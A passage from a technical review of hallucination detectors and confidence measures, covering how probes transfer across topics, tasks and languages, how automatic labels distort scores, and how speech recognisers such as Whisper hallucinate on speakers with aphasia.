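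Answer length mattered more than the change to medical topics. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. If a probe trained on long answers scores about 0.85, as in the main experiment, one trained on trivia would score about 0.75, no better than perplexity at 0.76. Long answers, however, are much more expensive to label than short ones.

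One likely reason is that a trivia probe is trained to score one answer to one question, whereas a long answer mixes true and false details about many things.

### From general to biomedical questions

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained probes on general questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then applied them unchanged to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They suspected that ordinary probes fail on new topics because an answer's hidden state also contains information about the question. Their method, QAOD, removes the part of the answer's hidden state $h_A$ that points in the same direction as the question's hidden state $h_Q$:

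$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, with $h_Q = (1, 1)$ for the question and $h_A = (3, 1)$ for the answer. The part of $h_A$ in the direction of $h_Q$ is $(2, 2)$, and subtracting it leaves $v = (1, -1)$. QAOD then selects the layers and individual numbers that best separate right from wrong answers and feeds them to a small neural network. One version uses only $v$, and another adds the question's hidden state.

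These are average AUROCs on BioASQ for four models with 2 to 30 billion parameters:

| Probe | Trained on BioASQ | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.799 | 0.587 |
| MIND, another neural network probe | 0.762 | 0.523 |
| QAOD with the question | 0.841 | 0.705 |
| QAOD without the question | 0.776 | 0.755 |

SAPLMA lost 0.212, while QAOD without the question lost 0.021. Including the question gave the best results when the training and test questions were similar but made the probe worse on new ones.

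SINdex, an untrained method that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an average AUROC of 0.785. It beat the best transferred probe on all four models, though by only 0.007 on the smallest. Token entropy averaged 0.609, which is poor but still higher than transferred SAPLMA. Probes need much less computation, however. QAOD adds about 2% to the time needed to generate an answer, while SINdex requires generating ten more answers.

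Removing the question's direction explains only part of QAOD's advantage over SAPLMA. SAPLMA had AUROCs of 0.553 on Qwen3-14B and 0.636 on Qwen3-30B. A version of QAOD that used the answer's full hidden state but kept the selection of layers and numbers had 0.661 and 0.724, and QAOD without the question had 0.767 and 0.775. On Qwen3-30B, the rest of the design therefore contributed more than the removal.

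### Detectors that recognise the task

A probe can get a good score by recognizing which task an answer came from, even if it can't tell hallucinations from other answers within a task. If a test set mixes equal numbers of answers from two tasks with hallucination rates of 80% and 20%, a detector that flags every answer from the first task has an AUROC of 0.80 on the mixture but 0.5 on each task alone.

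*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents and turn structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-text outputs, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged all data-to-text outputs had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.746 for the best published detector tested.

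Logistic regression on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.795 on the whole dataset, but only 0.638 to 0.690 on the separate tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.514, and the other detectors were also close to chance. They didn't test semantic entropy or a similar score for comparison, so the drop might partly be because errors on SQuAD are harder to detect. But SINdex had an AUROC of 0.757 on Llama-2-7B's SQuAD answers in Yao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the errors are detectable, although the two studies may have set up the task differently.

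Pooling tasks doesn't always distort the score this much. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 on all of RAGTruth and an average of 0.859 over its tasks.

Question-answering datasets allow similar shortcuts. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, also point to yes-or-no questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing, and to incomplete reference answers. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. To estimate how much a probe relies on the model's own knowledge, they subtract the score that the question alone makes possible:

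$$\text{score from the model's knowledge} \approx \text{full score} - \text{score from the question alone}$$

One study found that existing detectors relied heavily on the question and that detectors based on information about the model were more robust on new data.

Question difficulty may still be useful on new topics. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, probes that used only the question's hidden state had AUROCs of 0.711 and 0.730 on BioASQ for the two Qwen models, well above SAPLMA's. That hidden state may also contain information about whether the model knows the subject, so the result isn't evidence that the probes relied on difficulty alone.

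### From ready-made to generated answers

Lee and colleagues' near-perfect results on paired examples did not carry over to answers that a model writes itself. In a pilot experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made answers, but the direction $\delta$ learned from those answers scored only 0.477 on generated ones, slightly worse than guessing. A single direction is weaker than the full probe, but it had reached 0.815 on ready-made answers with the base version of the model.

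Probes also performed much worse when moved between datasets of ready-made answers. Lee and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA or one of two dialogue datasets, then adapted each probe to another of the three with 500 labelled examples. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset.

The directions were nearly unrelated between datasets, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, the similarity was about 0.85. Lee and colleagues conclude that different types of hallucination have different directions. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format and writing style, so the comparison can't rule out that the probes learned features of each dataset.

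### Checking the predictions from speech

The speech experiments suggested that a probe's advantage would sometimes disappear on new questions, and that how different the questions looked from the training data would not reliably predict when. Both predictions hold for hallucination probes. Small changes did little harm. When Simhi and colleagues tested probes on a different set of instructions from the one used in training, the probes performed within 5% of those trained on the new set. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change between layers, reports AUROCs of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. Larger changes had inconsistent effects. Mathematics looks further from factual prose than biomedical questions do from general ones, yet Obeso and colleagues' probes still worked on mathematics, while SAPLMA almost failed on the biomedical questions in BioASQ.

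On unfamiliar questions, the largest drops in the probes' performance were worse than those in speech recognition. Several probes fell to chance, whereas the lowest AUROC of Aggarwal and colleagues' confidence module on eight unfamiliar sets of recordings was 0.705. The evidence in the recording may limit the drop in speech recognition.

Simpler probes did not transfer better than complex ones. On Lee and colleagues' ready-made answers, a neural network and logistic regression differed by at most 0.002, so the neural network's extra complexity was unnecessary on familiar data. On SQuAD, both simple and complex detectors failed. The best transferred probe on BioASQ was a neural network, but so were the probes that did badly there. The choice of input seems to matter more than the type of classifier, as it did when Waheed and colleagues estimated the number of errors in transcripts.

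Fine-tuning the language model helped on new data, but less than in speech. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes beat their linear probes in AUROC by 0.040 and 0.033 on HealthBench for the smaller and larger models, and by 0.040 and 0.011 on MATH. For the larger model on MATH, however, LoRA reduced the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false alarm rate from 69% to 65%. In speech, fine-tuned Whisper-large beat the confidence module by an average of 0.123 on unfamiliar recordings, but that module started from random weights. The linear and LoRA probes both use a pretrained language model, so the smaller gain comes only from fine-tuning it.

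A pretrained model can also check another model's text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and used it to score the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, probably because a smaller model lacks some of the knowledge needed. Similarly, a weak recogniser was a poor reference for checking another recogniser's transcripts.

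The value of varied training data is less clear. Yao and colleagues trained on three question sets, and most of their probes still failed on BioASQ. Obeso and colleagues used a wider range of prompts, including biographies, legal cases and requests for citations, and their probes transferred well to medical answers. But those medical answers were long-form, like much of the training data, so variety may not be why the probes transferred.

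It is still unclear whether unlabelled answers from a new task can help a probe adapt to it. Lee and colleagues' adaptation needed 500 labelled examples, while Li and colleagues improved confidence estimates for speech recognition on new recordings without transcripts. HaloScope, a detector that learns from a model's unlabelled answers, had an AUROC of only 0.606 when Lee and colleagues tested it on their data, but those answers were ready-made and HaloScope was designed for generated ones.

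### Labels from word overlap

A recogniser's errors follow almost mechanically from aligning its output with a transcript. For language models, researchers often compare a free-form answer with a short reference using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words in this sequence and $R$ is the share of the reference's words, the score is

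$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has $P = 1/6$ and $R = 1$ against the reference "Paris", so it scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998" and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, which agreed with people much better. The table gives the AUROCs of three untrained detectors, averaged over three question sets. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states vary between sampled answers.

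| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

ROUGE-L made all three detectors look better on Mistral, but on Llama it did so only for EigenScore. The largest fall in AUROC was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

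Answer length explains much of the inflation. Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores even when they are correct, so a detector that responds to length appears to find hallucinations. The correlation between EigenScore and length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

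Length also helps somewhat to identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer. With labels from the judge, the average length of several sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. The study didn't test trained probes, but a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels could easily learn to detect length.

### Labels from a judging model

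A judging model's labels depend on its instructions. In the earlier *Pride and Prejudice* example, the reference contains only "Jane Austen", and the answer adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. A judge instructed to flag unsupported claims will label this answer a hallucination, while one instructed to flag false claims will do so only if the date is wrong.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers by factual correctness. The table compares automatic labels with these human labels. The entailment classifier tests whether the reference implies the answer, and the ROUGE-L thresholds were fitted to other answers in the sample.

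| Source of labels | Wrong labels | Correct answers called hallucinated | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.7% | 63 | 195 |
| Entailment classifier | 52.7% | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, told to find unsupported claims | 42.8% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, told to find false claims | 13.7% | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to find unsupported claims | 14.1% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to find false claims | 12.4% | 54 | 58 |

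Changing the instructions removed two-thirds of GPT-5.4's errors but hardly affected Claude's. A stronger judge therefore does not guarantee good labels, and Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic labels against a small set of human ones. The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5.

Label errors limit the AUROC that an honest detector can reach. Suppose a detector separates true from false answers perfectly but can't predict the labeller's mistakes. Its measured AUROC is

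$$\frac{a + b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right and $b$ is the share of "correct" labels that are right. For GPT-5.4 with the better instructions, $a$ is 0.82 and $b$ is 0.90, so a perfect detector would score 0.86. With the ROUGE-L labels it would score only 0.73.

Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. With labels of that quality, a perfect detector could score at most about 0.82, whatever the share of hallucinated entities. But their probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 on long answers. Either Claude's labels were better on real answers than on the planted errors, or the probes also learned to predict its mistakes. For example, Claude may label a real but obscure person as hallucinated because it finds little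 evidence online, and a probe could learn to flag obscure names.

A person checked 50 of the labels on real answers and agreed with 84% of them, but that sample is too small to decide between these explanations. A probe that has learned the labeller's habits could lose accuracy on a dataset labelled differently, even if it detects hallucinations just as well there. Testing transfer on answers that people have checked would separate this loss from a real decline in detection.

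## New speakers, groups and languages

An estimator is trained on some people's speech and then scores the words of others, who may differ in voice, accent, pace and vocabulary. Researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain tried adapting the estimator to each speaker. They started with online lectures, because the same lecturer often appears in many videos and the website has a record of who is speaking.

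### Adapting the estimator to one lecturer

*Speaker-adapted confidence measures for speech recognition of video lectures* (Sanchez-Cortina, Andrés Ferrer and colleagues, 2016) estimated each word's confidence using a logistic regression with speaker-dependent inputs. The adapted version beat the unadapted one on both English lectures from videoLectures.net and Spanish lectures from poliMedia. *ASR Confidence Estimation with Speaker-Adapted Recurrent Neural Networks* (del-Agua, Piqueras and colleagues, 2016) replaced the regression with a neural network that processes the transcript in both directions. Adapting the network to the speaker cut the confidence error rate, or share of misjudged words, by 4.6% on LibriSpeech audiobooks.

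The most detailed results come from Del-Agua, Giménez and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Adapted Confidence Measures for ASR using Deep Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their estimator used 20 numbers for each word, including its duration and several kinds of word posterior, along with a learned representation of the word. They trained it on about 960 hours of audiobooks read by 1,210 people, then applied it to eight TED speakers with four talks each. For each speaker, they adapted the estimator on three talks with correct transcripts and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until every talk had been the test talk.

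To adapt the network, Del-Agua and colleagues continued training it on the speaker's own words in very small steps, and they held back part of the speaker's data to decide when to stop. Both precautions keep the network close to what it learned from the 1,210 readers. Three talks last only about half an hour and contain some 6,000 words, so without them the network could easily learn patterns that occur in the talks by chance.

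Each row below is one speaker, from the lowest word error rate to the highest.

| Word error rate | Confidence error rate, unadapted | Adapted | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 9.03% | 8.29% | 8.2% |
| 14.9% | 9.04% | 8.79% | 2.8% |
| 19.3% | 12.23% | 11.53% | 5.7% |
| 22.0% | 13.86% | 13.21% | 4.7% |
| 23.0% | 13.21% | 12.81% | 3.0% |
| 23.6% | 14.42% | 14.16% | 1.8% |
| 25.5% | 14.09% | 14.06% | 0.2% |
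| 26.8% | 15.87% | 15.48% | 2.5% |
| All: 20.8% | 12.66% | 12.21% | 3.6% |

Adapting the confidence estimator to each speaker helped all eight speakers, but only slightly. Accepting every word as correct would misjudge 1,735 of every 10,000 words. The unadapted estimator misjudged 1,266, and adaptation reduced that by another 45. The three speakers with the worst recognition results gained least, although eight people are too few to establish a pattern. Del-Agua and colleagues suggest that the gain depends on the amount and quality of each speaker's data. For almost all speakers, a tenth of the data, about three minutes of speech, was enough for some improvement.

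Some of the gain may have come from adapting the estimator to TED talks in general rather than to the speaker, because it had been trained only on audiobooks before it was given the three talks. Adapting it to talks by other people would have shown how much of the gain came from this. The earlier gain of 4.6% is better evidence for a speaker effect, since the training and test recordings were all audiobooks. On the other hand, Del-Agua and colleagues chose the decision threshold from each speaker's own transcripts even for the unadapted estimator, which gave the baseline some of the benefit of adaptation.

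### More errors, or worse confidence?

Recognisers make more errors on some groups of speakers than on others, but their confidence scores can still be equally reliable for each group. If a recogniser gets 5% of one group's words wrong and 20% of another's, well-calibrated scores should average 0.95 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. The scores are less reliable for the second group if they stay near 0.95, or if they no longer rank its wrong words below its right ones. To test this, researchers would need to compare the groups on transcripts with similar error rates.

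*ASR and Emotional Speech* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough comparison of confidence with error rate, across emotions instead of groups of people. On a set of dialogues recorded in a laboratory, the word error rate was 22.8% for angry speech and 38.9% for happy speech. An end-to-end recogniser's average confidence was 0.96 for angry speech and between 0.92 and 0.95 for happy speech, depending on the length of the utterance. Its confidence was therefore lower for happy speech, as it should be, but by at most 4 percentage points, while the error rate was 16 points higher. Confidence fell further in Kaldi, an older kind of recogniser, from about 0.90 for angry speech to between 0.80 and 0.86 for happy speech. The study doesn't give error rates by emotion for each recogniser, so the exact size of the mismatch is uncertain.

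Recalibration brought Kaldi's average confidence scores for the two emotions to within 5 points of each other. The researchers took this as a sign that scoring was now more equal across emotions. But if transcripts of happy speech contain many more errors, their confidence scores should be clearly lower, and nearly equal averages would hide the difference from anyone using the scores.

*Utterance-Level Neural Confidence Measure for End-to-End Children Speech Recognition* (Liu and Lee, 2021) describes a network trained to accept or reject whole utterances by children. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) applies confidence scores to speech affected by a disorder. Such work can be useful, but it doesn't establish whether confidence is worse for these groups than for others at the same error rate. Evidence on accents and dialects is weaker still. *Does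 Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations, but it found no apparent link to the dialect, and the finding does not concern confidence.

### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

More is known about hallucinations in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in 1.7% of the transcripts of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those of a control group. When the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. One speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl.

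Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of those from other speakers. In a regression that included pauses and the number of words, longer pauses significantly raised the risk of a hallucination, while the effect of aphasia was no longer significant at the 5% level.

Koenecke and colleagues found the hallucinations by transcribing each recording twice and checking by hand where the two transcripts differed. This method missed any sentence that Whisper hallucinated the same way both times, so the researchers consider their count too low. The difference between the groups could also be wrong if repeated hallucinations are more common in one of them. SelfCheckGPT relies on the same idea and can also miss hallucinations that are repeated.

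In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, researchers retested the 187 recordings that had produced hallucinations, and only 12 still did. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 92 of the original 187 recordings but 9 of the remaining 12, so the update may have helped them less, though the numbers are small.

Much of the same team studied the subject again in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), using transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed 56 hallucinations by Whisper, 53 of them in recordings of speakers with aphasia. Hallucinations occurred in at least 1.2% of those recordings and 0.2% of the control group's. This time, aphasia raised the odds of a hallucination about 4.5 times even after the team accounted for pauses, background noise and other factors. The two studies may differ partly because the newer one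 used longer recordings, which covered whole turns in the conversation instead of single sentences.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper with more accurate word timings. On the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, it produced no harmful hallucinations but repeated words in a loop on ten of them. The developers removed the repetitions by deleting tokens shorter than 50 milliseconds. Nobody can say a word that quickly, so they could find the errors from timing alone, without token probabilities. A later Whisper model, large-v3, still wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech in an experiment cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

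These studies count hallucinations but don't measure confidence. They don't show whether Whisper's token probabilities were low on the invented sentences, or whether those probabilities were less useful for detecting hallucinations when the speaker had aphasia.

The labels for such a test would also depend on the style of the reference transcript. If someone says "he he wanted to" and the recogniser writes exactly that, both copies of "he" count as correct against a word-for-word reference, but one counts as an error against a tidied reference. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which style they preferred, and all six chose the version without fillers, fragments and repetitions. An estimator trained on word-for-word references would therefore give high confidence to words that these users want left out.

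### What a speaker corresponds to in a chatbot

A speaker's voice affects all the audio a recogniser receives from that person. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a user trait that stays the same across questions, such as language, dialect or usual phrasing. Language is the easiest of these to study. It affects how much the model can answer correctly, and also how it generates text, because models split Bengali or Urdu text into more tokens than English text of the same length.

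In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared detectors in five languages, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to name the capital of a place, such as the seat of a Texas county. The researchers trained probes on the models' attention scores at the first token of the answer. The table gives averages over the four models, with some values calculated from the reported percentage changes. The last three columns are AUROCs.

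| Language of the question | Answers right | Probe trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on each language still performed fairly well, even though the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Probes trained only on English did little better than chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages together recovered almost all of the lost performance.

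Labeling errors may explain part of the remaining difference between English and the other languages. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. When they checked this rule, it was correct for more than 95% of English answers and more than 88% of answers in the other languages. Noisier labels lower the AUROC of even a good detector. The detectors were also less stable on multiple-choice questions. On humanities questions in Bengali, the AUROC of a similar probe was 22% lower than in English, and accuracy was 36% lower.

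A detector with the same ranking ability in two languages can still protect users unequally. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in both English and Urdu. With the accuracies in the table, about 11% of the answers it lets through in English are wrong:

$$\frac{0.23 \times 0.3}{0.23 \times 0.3 + 0.77 \times 0.7} \approx 0.11$$

In Urdu the same calculation gives 0.55, so more than half of the unflagged answers are wrong. To give Urdu speakers the same protection, a developer would need a much stricter threshold, and the chatbot would also withhold many correct answers.

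Adapting a detector to a language is realistic, but adapting it to one user is harder than adapting a confidence measure to one speaker. Three minutes of transcribed speech provide about 600 labelled words. To get as many labels for a chatbot user, the user would have to ask hundreds of questions and someone would have to check the answers.

### Between English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested probes in both directions between two languages. They translated the TruthfulQA questions into Arabic and kept the 772 whose meaning survived. Their probe was a small neural network. Its inputs described how a model's hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, together with its token probabilities. These are the AUROCs:

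| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.584 |

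Switching languages lowered detection scores by 0.12 to 0.14 on average, but hardly any model's drop was close to the average. Phi-4-mini's probe lost almost nothing in either direction, contrary to the paper's statement that transfer between languages consistently made detection worse. SILMA's probe did worse than guessing, tending to rate false answers above true ones. SILMA and ALLaM are both built mainly for Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that such models represent the two languages less similarly than models trained on a more balanced mixture.

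Token probabilities are generally lower in Arabic, so to help the probes work across languages, the researchers rescaled the inputs separately for each language so that their distributions matched. This requires a batch of answers in the new language, but the answers don't need labels.

They also trained probes on either the Arabic TruthfulQA or HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the other. Probes trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA averaged 0.699 on HalluScore, slightly better than the 0.681 of probes trained on HalluScore itself. Probes trained on HalluScore averaged 0.676 on the Arabic TruthfulQA, compared with 0.745 for probes trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA itself. Changing the question set therefore hurt performance less than changing the language in these tests.

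The HalluScore results are uncertain, however, because the models answered so few of its questions correctly. Phi-4-mini's probe had an F1 of 0.978 in every run, which is the score a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if only about nine of them were correct. An AUROC based on so few correct answers can change a lot by chance.

### Dialects and groups of users

Detectors that don't use a model's internal states also vary in performance between languages. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) looked for hallucinated passages by comparing the probabilities that models specialised in different languages assigned to the text. The overlap between the passages it flagged and those people marked was around 0.3 across 14 languages, where 1 is a perfect match, but reached 0.42 in Italian.

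Comparisons of hallucination rates can't replace this kind of test. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports lower rates in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic. A trained classifier counted the hallucinations, so some of the difference could come from it making more mistakes in Danish and Icelandic. The same content can also take more tokens in a less common language, which gives the classifier more chances to find a hallucination.

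None of these studies measures whether, within a single language, a detector misses more false answers or raises more false alarms for some groups of users than for others, such as speakers of a particular dialect or people writing in a second language. The closest result is that Simhi and colleagues' probes performed almost as well when the wording of the prompt's instructions changed. But researchers wrote all of those instructions, which may be far more alike than questions from different users.

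### How an average hides a group

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's questions are in English, where its detector has an AUROC of 0.80, and 5% are in Urdu, where the AUROC is 0.52. The overall AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If both languages had the same error rate, about 90% of these pairs would be entirely English and only 0.25% entirely Urdu. Taking 0.66 for the mixed pairs, the overall AUROC is

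$$0.9025 \times 0.80 + 0.095 \times 0.66 + 0.0025 \times 0.52 \approx 0.79$$

A developer who looked only at this number would see a difference of 0.01 and miss that the detector is nearly useless in Urdu.

When error rates differ between groups, a detector's overall score can be better than its score for any single group. The model makes more errors in Urdu, so a detector would improve its overall score just by recognising the language, as detectors did in RAGTruth by recognising the task.

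Reporting results separately for speakers with and without aphasia may not be enough. Across the six recognisers that Mei and colleagues tested, the word error rate averaged 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. A single figure for aphasia would be too high for the fluent group and too low for the non-fluent group. The ranking of the recognisers also varied by subgroup. Whisper ranked third of six for people with the mildest type of aphasia and last for those with the most severe.

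It may also be useful to group errors by type, instead of grouping people. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) concludes that how easily hallucinations can be detected depends on the model's behavior, and that detectors must also catch consistently wrong answers. If a model repeats the same falsehoods more often in one language, a method based on disagreement between samples will miss more errors there, even if it works equally well on unstable answers in every language.

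Measuring the miss rate for a small group takes a lot of data. To measure a rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 80 wrong answers from the group. If the model gets 5% of the group's questions wrong, the developer has to check about 1,600 answers to find that many. In Mei and colleagues' study, the group with the most severe aphasia had 12 people.

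## Both kinds of detector on speech language models

In a speech language model, an encoder turns a recording into a long series of audio tokens. A language model then produces text from these tokens and a written instruction, such as a request to transcribe or translate the speech. These models misrecognise words as older recognisers do, and they sometimes invent whole sentences, which is an error also seen in chatbots. Researchers can therefore test untrained confidence scores and trained detectors on the same outputs, and check those outputs against a transcript.

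Models that accept audio still hallucinate often. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests ten of them on 12,000 open-ended questions about recordings. Even Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a hallucination rate of 36.5%, though all ten models hallucinated less on speech than on music or other sounds.

### Invented sentences and misheard words

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) separates phonetic errors, which sound like what the speaker said, from hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the recording in sound or meaning. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*. One recogniser transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which is mostly wrong but close in sound. Another hallucinated "How much is the tail?" where a lawyer had referred to a page and paragraph.

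Atwany and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compare transcripts with the correct text and label each as a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. The table gives the word error rate as a share of words and the hallucination rate as a share of recordings.

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3, word errors | Whisper, hallucinations | Qwen2-Audio, word errors | Qwen2-Audio, hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
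| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Company earnings calls | 3.4% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 25.5% | 22.8% |
| Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% | 35.7% | 14.9% |

Whisper had about the same word error rate on the medical and court recordings but hallucinated more than three times as often on the court recordings. On the medical recordings, the speech language model Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate a third higher than Whisper's and a hallucination rate five times as high.

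Hallucinations also became more common as the recordings became less like audiobooks. Atwany and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the average internal representations of each dataset with those of the audiobooks. The difference had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in hallucinations, slightly stronger than with the increase in word errors. There were only about a dozen datasets, and the unfamiliar ones were often also noisy, so the correlation can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

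The hallucination rates themselves are rough. On transcripts with many errors, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed 71% of the time. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented words in transcripts of difficult earnings-call recordings. GPT-4o mini found 63% of the hallucinations in Whisper large-v3's transcripts, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. It therefore flagged about twice as many transcripts as the annotators did, perhaps because the annotators counted only words with no phonetic link to the audio.

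A logistic regression on Whisper's internal state did better than GPT-4o mini on the same recordings, with a recall of 59% and a precision of 54%, even though only GPT-4o mini was given the correct transcript. Comparisons between datasets in the table are therefore more reliable than the individual rates.

### When one wrong word reverses the meaning

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, introduced SHALLOW, which scores transcripts in four ways. A lexical score counts inserted, replaced and dropped words. A phonetic score measures how different the transcript sounds from the reference, and a morphological score covers grammar and sentence structure. The semantic score measures changes in meaning:

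$$\text{SE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{LS} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{GS}$$

LS compares stretches of one to three words with the reference. GS compares whole sentences and adds a penalty if an entailment classifier finds a contradiction between them.

In one medical recording, a recogniser left out the "not" in "i can not rotate my neck". The word error rate was only 17%, but the semantic score was 0.61. When it wrote "i can not breathe" for "i cant breathe", the word error rate was 67%, but the semantic score was only 0.11.

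All four scores rose closely with the word error rate when it was low. The link weakened as transcripts got worse, and eventually reversed for the semantic and grammar scores. Averaged over whole datasets, the scores and the word error rate still tend to rise together. For example, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 4.0% and a semantic score of 0.05 on audiobooks, compared with 30.9% and 0.28 on dinner-party conversations.

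An ordinary phonetic error can get a high semantic score, so a high score doesn't prove a hallucination. One recogniser wrote "in its hole" for "in its hold", and the error scored 0.66. Researchers who use the score to label training data for a detector may therefore label such errors as hallucinations.

### Four measurements of attention

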